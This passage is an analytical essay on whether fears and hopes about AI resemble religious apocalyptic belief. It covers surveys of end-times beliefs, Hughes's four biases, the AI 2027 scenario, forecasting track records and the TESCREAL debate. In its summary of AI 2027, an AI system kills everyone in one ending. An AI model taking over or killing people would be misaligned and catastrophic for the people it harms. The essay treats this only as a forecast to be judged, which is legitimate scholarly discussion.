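Billet, White and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on the second premise in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then used it in a preregistered survey of 1,409 Americans. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the questionnaire measures five things: how soon people expect the end, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will, how much personal control people feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. The last four resemble distinctions that Hughes had drawn from history.

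The respondents were Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Each respondent read about one of five kinds of risk, chosen at random, including technological risks such as unregulated AI. They then rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it.

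People who expected the end soon saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw greater risks, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme action. Hughes sorts believers by what they think humans can do, which would predict this difference. According to Petrova, the patterns remained after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

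The researchers were also puzzled that people who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk but also gave more support to extreme action against it. In remarks reported by the German broadcaster DW, Billet said that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. Hughes would call such people hopeful messianists. Billet's remark explains their tolerance of risk better than it explains their support for extreme measures.

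These results show that end-of-the-world beliefs are associated with different judgements of risk, but the researchers would need to know how severe the risks really are to tell whose judgements are distorted. Support for extreme action isn't clearly a sign of health either, because the options included martial law, and Hughes counts a readiness to accept authoritarian rule among the symptoms of dysfunctional millennialism.

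The survey also can't separate cause from effect. Belief in a coming end may make people take risks more seriously, or people who already find the risks frightening may come to believe that the end is near. UBC Psychology's press release, *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, quotes Billet as saying that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. That goes further than his data, since people in his survey who expected the end soon were more willing to act. Research on religion and climate attitudes is no clearer. The cross-national study *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* calls the evidence on eschatology "mixed" and cites young evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal.

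### Does talk of doom make people passive?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that constant warnings of doom encourage fatalism. If humanity is finished, he wrote, people may as well eat, drink and be merry. His evidence came from *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015), a survey of 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia conducted in early 2013. Of these, 54 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that the existing way of life would end within a century, and 24 per cent thought the same of human extinction. Pinker pointed out that most of those who expected their way of life to end also agreed that the future looks grim and that people must therefore concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love.

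The majority was 52 per cent, and 42 per cent of the less pessimistic respondents also agreed. The survey included other statements, and respondents could agree with as many as they liked. The table shows the percentage who agreed with four of them, grouped by how likely they thought each outcome was.

| Statement (paraphrased) | End of way of life: below 50% | End of way of life: 50% or more | Extinction: below 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
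|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future is grim, so look after ourselves and loved ones | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 27 | 44 | 29 | 58 |
| We must transform our worldview and way of life | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |

The statement about enjoying life now is the closest to Pinker's "eat, drink, and be merry". People who expected their way of life to end were slightly less likely to agree with the statement, while those who expected extinction were somewhat more likely to. But more than three-quarters of every group wanted to transform the way people live, so most pessimists were not indifferent to the future. This somewhat supports the usual reply to Pinker, that fear can motivate people as well as paralyse them.

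None of these figures shows that warnings cause passivity. Randle and Eckersley found that people who thought extinction likely also reported slightly more stress and more worry about their own lives. Generally anxious people might expect the worst for humanity and want to protect their families, without either attitude causing the other. The survey also recorded what people agreed with, which may differ from what they do.

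The largest difference in the table fits another of Hughes's claims, that millennialists divide the world into friends and enemies. Belief in a final conflict between good and evil was twice as common among people who thought extinction likely as among the others. But someone who believes in biblical prophecy would have reason to believe both, so the figure may not apply to secular fears about technology.

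### Laws, pauses and violence

On page 84 Hughes claims that all four biases lead people to underestimate what collective action can do. This is true of fatalists by definition. It is true of apocalyptic pessimists only if they think no one can stop the disaster, which his definition of apocalypticism doesn't require. He says messianists want public approval for their own mission and have no interest in winning support for a policy.

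The claim fits the small circle of Singularitarians Hughes knew better than it fits later AI campaigners, who fear the worst and ask for state action on a very large scale. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In *Time* magazine that year, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by international agreement. In October 2025 the institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be safe and strong public support for building it.

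Hughes could reply that anyone who campaigns for a law has overcome the bias, but then no campaign could count against his claim. His own examples of collective action inspired by millennial hope, such as the American civil rights movement, also count against it.

Inaction can also have causes unrelated to the Millennium. Yudkowsky describes experiments by Latané and Darley in which smoke came under the door of a room. When people were alone, 75 per cent left to report it, but only 10 per cent did when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. People may likewise do nothing about a catastrophe because everyone around them looks calm.

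Hughes also predicts violence. Believers who think the future of humanity is at stake may treat opponents as enemies to sweep aside, and heretics as worse than enemies. He cites the Jonestown deaths, the Oklahoma City bombing, Al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. Whenever believers give particular scientists, politicians or firms a special role in the end times, he writes, "we can expect similar violence in the future". His precedent for this is the Unabomber, who sent bombs to people he associated with technology.

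A recent attack resembles this prediction in some respects. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that someone firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, had written about his opposition to AI companies, and carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. In June the police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel, because they thought she might have helped him.

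If the allegations are true, the attacker singled out particular people and a particular firm. But no court had established his motive when ABC7 San Francisco reported on the case in July, and people can oppose AI companies without holding any belief about the end of the world. Hughes gives no rate or time limit for the violence he expects, so neither one attack nor a decade without violence would settle whether he is right. He also chose his examples from movements that turned violent. To estimate the danger, he would have to count the believers who name a villain and never hurt anyone.

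Hughes's remedy, which doesn't depend on the prediction, is to regulate whole fields of technology rather than particular actors, because any scientist or firm may do both good and harm. A general law on AI would meet that condition. But only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced systems, so even a law that names no one will have obvious targets.

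## How critics of AI scenarios use the comparison with religion

Critics often compare predictions about AI with religious beliefs about the end of the world, but very few of them cite Hughes's chapter. Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist and early reader of the chapter, cited it in a blog post and restated the four biases in Mormon terms. He reminded utopian optimists that, according to scripture, the Millennium will not be the end of evil. He told fatalists that they could treat the grim prophecies as warnings, meant to make people work to prevent the events they describe. This view, which Cannon combined with belief in the Millennium, is the avertive apocalypticism that Hughes's typology leaves out.

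In 2018 the writer Thomas Hornigold also named Hughes, in an essay that argued for considering outcomes between utopia and apocalypse. Other direct responses are hard to find. Several later critics draw on "Apocalyptic AI", an article that the religion scholar Robert Geraci published in the same year as Hughes's chapter. Geraci compared popular books on robotics with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers who felt alienated from their world waited for God to end history, create a new world and raise them in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect minds to move into machines and enjoy a virtual paradise, and they think evolution, rather than God, guarantees this. The match is close only for people who hope to upload their minds, because someone who thinks AI will kill everybody doesn't expect a new world or a new body.

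Susannah Crockford's 2021 dictionary entry for CDAMM, *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, covers both hopes and fears about AI. Drawing on Geraci, Crockford suggests that the hopeful version could be a form of postmillennialism, because people create the golden age through gradual action in the present. Hughes, by contrast, had read most Singularitarians as fatalists. Kurzweil's work can support either reading, since he wants inventors to keep inventing but also calls the outcome destiny.

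### Three claims in one comparison

People who compare AI scenarios with religion may be making any of three claims. The mildest is that the scenarios are structured like religious stories. A stronger claim is that this structure biases the people who tell them, and the strongest is that it makes the scenarios less likely to be true. Hughes holds only the first two. A close reading can show that the first is true. The second needs evidence about the people telling the stories, and the third needs evidence that stories with this structure turn out false more often than others with equal support.

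Critics often move from comparing AI scenarios with religion to making separate objections. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, describes the Singularity as a fusion of religion with love of technology and repeats the gibe "the rapture of the geeks". His objections, however, would apply equally to a prediction that didn't resemble religion. He argues that nobody has shown how material technology could escape material limits, and that technology companies seem unlikely to share their privileges with everyone else.

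Critics also disagree about how the religious form of these stories affects people. In *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, Mascareño (2024) compares stories about climate change and AI and argues that they portray catastrophe as inevitable yet avoidable if people act now. On this account, apocalyptic stories justify political action and spending, whereas Hughes feared they would make people passive.

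### *AI 2027* and its two endings

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, the United States and China race each other as AI systems learn to write software and then to do AI research. By September 2027 the systems do all the AI research, about 50 times faster than people did. After a whistleblower goes to the press, a committee of laboratory leaders and politicians has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee continues at full speed and the AI kills everyone. In the other, it slows down and puts more work into making the AI safe. New medicines then arrive every week and most people live on a basic income, while power becomes concentrated among those who control the AI.

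Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario of the same name both as a forecast and as fiction that promotes its authors' "millenarian thought". Most of the review concerns the forecast. In the scenario, superhuman programmers make research five times faster in March 2027, and later systems make it 2,000 times faster by April 2028. The reviewer expects the programmers to make research between 1.2 and 3 times faster, because laboratories are short of computing power for experiments. The laboratory in the story runs 200,000 copies of its AI programmer, which leaves only about 25 advanced chips per copy for testing ideas.

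This is a good objection, and it has nothing to do with religion. The reviewer instead uses religion to explain how the authors could call such generous assumptions conservative. That is a claim about bias, and the only evidence for it is the assumptions themselves, which could also come from an ordinary mistake about how laboratories work.

Hughes's four biases can be turned into questions about the same scenario. The first is whether it is too optimistic. The gentler ending has cures and leisure, but also mass unemployment and rule by a few, so it is far from a perfect world.

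A reader can then ask whether the authors are too gloomy. Extinction is one of two endings, and 2027 was the year they thought most likely, but a note quoted in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* puts their median dates between 2028 and 2032. However, superintelligence arrives in both endings, and there is no third ending in which research stalls, although the authors' own estimates allow for one. One of them gave an 80 per cent range of one month to four years for the step of making the AI programmer cheap and fast enough.

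The scenario is only partly fatalistic. The committee's decision determines whether humanity survives, so choices plainly matter, but this one comes late and belongs to very few people. Foreign governments find out about the race and cannot stop it. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, criticized the scenario for making frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and for "burying leverage points for action".

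Messianism describes the plot better than it describes the authors. One American committee decides the fate of the species, but in one ending its decision is disastrous, and the story reads as a warning against leaving such a decision to a committee. Still, a reader could conclude that only people close to the leading laboratory matter. Inference Magazine also objects to this, arguing that other countries would not be so irrelevant.

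Hughes's questions are useful here because they suggest an ending and a set of actors that could be added to the scenario. They don't help with predicting dates. The reviewer thinks the superhuman programmer could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035, and only evidence about AI research can narrow that range.

### Old prophecies and present policy

Thelot (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the resemblance in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, arguing that warnings about AI are "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as expressions of ancient anxieties. Thelot divides millenarian stories into six steps: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a period of tribulation, a threat to humanity's existence, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, human bodies are flawed, and the prophecy is that technology will free people from them. Job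 losses and upheaval follow, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, a brilliant researcher solves the problem, and an age of abundance begins.

Thelot has to combine the beliefs of different people to fill all six steps. The flawed body and the digital paradise come mainly from optimists, and the threat of extinction from pessimists. Thelot also describes the cataclysm as necessary for paradise to arrive, but people who fear extinction by AI think extinction would rule paradise out. The essay's example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. A real asteroid on course for the Earth would fit the pattern just as well, and Yudkowsky objects to such labels for this reason.

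Thelot's other question, about who would share in the promised abundance, is more useful for policy because it would still matter, and be more urgent, if the forecasts were true.

Ben Landau-Taylor is more careful about truth in his April 2026 *Palladium* essay. He thinks medieval millenarians make a poor comparison, because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas modern people expect technology to destroy civilisation. He dates this fear to the end of the First World War and follows it through nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming to AI. In his account, intellectuals first describe a danger that would be fatal if it became extreme enough. Some then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest.

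Landau-Taylor says that each prediction still needs to be judged on its technical merits. He objects that people show a disaster is possible and then announce that it is near, so readers of any AI scenario can check whether it supports the second claim or only the first. His history is less helpful as a record of false alarms, because people prevented some of the harm, and a warning that leads to prevention looks mistaken if judged only by whether the disaster happened. He reports that wealthy countries required factories to install pollution-control equipment, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

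### What 81 papers assume

The essays above concern a few prominent texts. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for similar habits across the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the remaining 188 abstracts and kept 110 papers, then dropped 29 of those after a full reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 papers left.

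Many of the papers defined AI by its rivalry with humans. Many also tied the loss of control to machine consciousness or autonomy, and moved from existing systems to a general intelligence without explaining how one would lead to the other. Calculated dates and probabilities were very common, and the reviewers think they make speculation seem precise. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, companies and politics that AI development depends on. The reviewers describe the conviction that a Singularity is coming as "at times, quasi-messianic". They mean that it is very confident, which in Hughes's terms is closer to fatalism than to messianism because it involves no chosen leader or movement.

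Bareis and colleagues say that "many" or "some" papers show each habit but don't give counts, so a reader can't tell how common the quasi-messianic ones are. They acknowledge that the databases miss part of the debate, including critics who publish elsewhere. They searched on 27 September 2024, before *AI 2027* was published. Their complaint that politics and economics are missing hardly applies to that scenario, whose plot depends on computing budgets, company revenues and rivalry between two governments.

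These critics conclude that such futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible outcomes that policymakers must prioritise. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a paper's argument is incomplete if it ignores the supply of chips. The danger the paper describes could still be real.

### Does a religious shape make a prediction less likely?

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay that an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, directly defends the strongest of the three claims. It responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10 per cent from misaligned AI and about 0.1 per cent from climate change. The student argues that predictions of the end have a terrible record, so anyone who makes a new one must show why it deserves more trust. According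 to the student, climate scientists can do this, because 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 all correctly projected warming, and 10 of them came close to the observed rate. AI researchers, the student says, had repeatedly promised too much, and their predictions share a history with Christian apocalypticism. The student was 95 per cent confident that the parallel exists but unsure how much it should lower the credibility of the predictions.

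The argument from shared history risks the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief false because of where it came from. Johannes Kepler looked for laws of planetary motion partly because he believed God had designed the heavens geometrically, and he found them. Origins do matter when the main evidence for a belief is the word of the people who hold it. Ord relied partly on a survey of AI researchers, and if religious hopes had distorted their answers, the survey would deserve less weight. But a critic would have to show the distortion, and the best-known test for it, which compared forecast dates with forecasters' lifespans, found no sign of it.

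A little probability theory shows how much work the resemblance would have to do. Observing that a warning has an apocalyptic shape should change the odds that it is true by this factor:

new odds = old odds × (share of true warnings with the shape ÷ share of false warnings with the shape)

If, for illustration, 80 per cent of true warnings of extinction have the shape and 90 per cent of false ones do, Ord's 10 per cent estimate would fall to about 9 per cent. For it to fall to his figure for climate change, false warnings would need to have the shape about 111 times as often as true ones. That is hard to believe, because any true warning of extinction must describe a threatened end and will probably urge people to act before it comes.

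The record of failed predictions seems to offer stronger evidence, but how strong depends on which predictions are counted. The success rate is zero for beliefs in the coming of a new world but well above zero for predictions that some technology will transform ordinary life, and AI belongs to both groups. People in these debates call this "reference class tennis", since each side can keep answering the other's category with one of its own. The student's comparison with climate science also mixes two different kinds of success. The climate models correctly predicted a rise in temperature, and the equivalent test for AI would be whether predictions of what the systems can do were correct.

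Scott Alexander made a well-known reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten to a cruder version of the argument, in which someone names a past false alarm, such as overpopulation or a historical panic about coffee, and infers that AI will be safe too. Alexander points out that one false alarm is no reason to think every alarm is false. A long list of false alarms is better evidence than a single example, but only if the cases, unlike coffee, resemble AI in ways that affect the danger.

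The student acknowledges a further difficulty, survivorship, at the start of the essay. If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be alive to record it. People looking back will therefore always find that every such prediction failed, however great the danger was, so the failures are almost no evidence about the danger. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of famine or of the Millennium, since people would have survived to see those come true, and it gives no positive reason to expect extinction.

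### Forecasts that someone can score

Defenders of AI forecasting can also point out that forecasters attach dates and probabilities to their claims, other people score those claims, and the forecasters revise them. Dates and revisions alone prove little, since the Millerites also set dates and moved them when nothing happened. But the Millerites did not make a series of smaller predictions that outsiders could check along the way.

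AI forecasters now have such a record. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people chosen for their strong forecasting records) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he had predicted that AI models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

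These results undercut a premise of *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*. AI researchers did promise too much in earlier decades, but most forecasters in this period underestimated progress. Readers who discounted the bold forecasts because they sounded like prophecy would have become less accurate. The reviewer for Inference Magazine likewise thought *AI 2027* was far too aggressive in projecting $120 billion in revenue for its leading company in 2027. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. The scenario's figure for one company may still prove too high, but it no longer looks absurd.

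The AI Futures Project (November 2026) sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50 per cent chance of its arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, a claim that people can check fairly soon. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is a narrow base. But they make the 2027 forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, which a fatalist in Hughes's sense would have no reason to do.

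Todd's results concern how fast AI improves and spreads, so they don't show that it will destroy humanity or perfect human life. A prediction of doom also needs claims about what advanced systems will do and whether people can control them, and a prediction of utopia needs claims about who will own the systems and share the proceeds. Forecasters can be wrong about these claims even if they are right about the speed. Nobody would be left to check a prediction of extinction if it came true, so any evidence for that final step in the argument has to come from earlier and smaller failures of control.

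### Hughes and the TESCREAL dispute

Hughes later had to answer critics who grouped his movement with others. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a set of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the pursuit of human-level AI to these movements and connect its promise of utopia with eugenics.

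In 2023 Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied with the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They agreed with some of the criticisms of these philosophies and of the rich men who promote them, but they thought the acronym turned separate movements into a single reactionary plot and ignored each movement's progressive wing. They wanted the political left to develop its own hopes for technology instead of condemning the subject. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan also asks whether the label is informative. Hughes and Sennesh were still arguing against the label in July 2025, in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times*.

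The reply is consistent with Hughes's earlier work, in which he insisted on the differences among transhumanists. But it is awkward for his 2008 chapter, whose category of millennialism is far wider than TESCREAL. He would answer that he was comparing how people think, whereas Torres and Gebru claim that the movements are historically and socially connected. Such connections can be checked by looking for shared founders, funders and institutions, and some are real, including Hughes's own partnership with Bostrom, whose work is central to longtermism.
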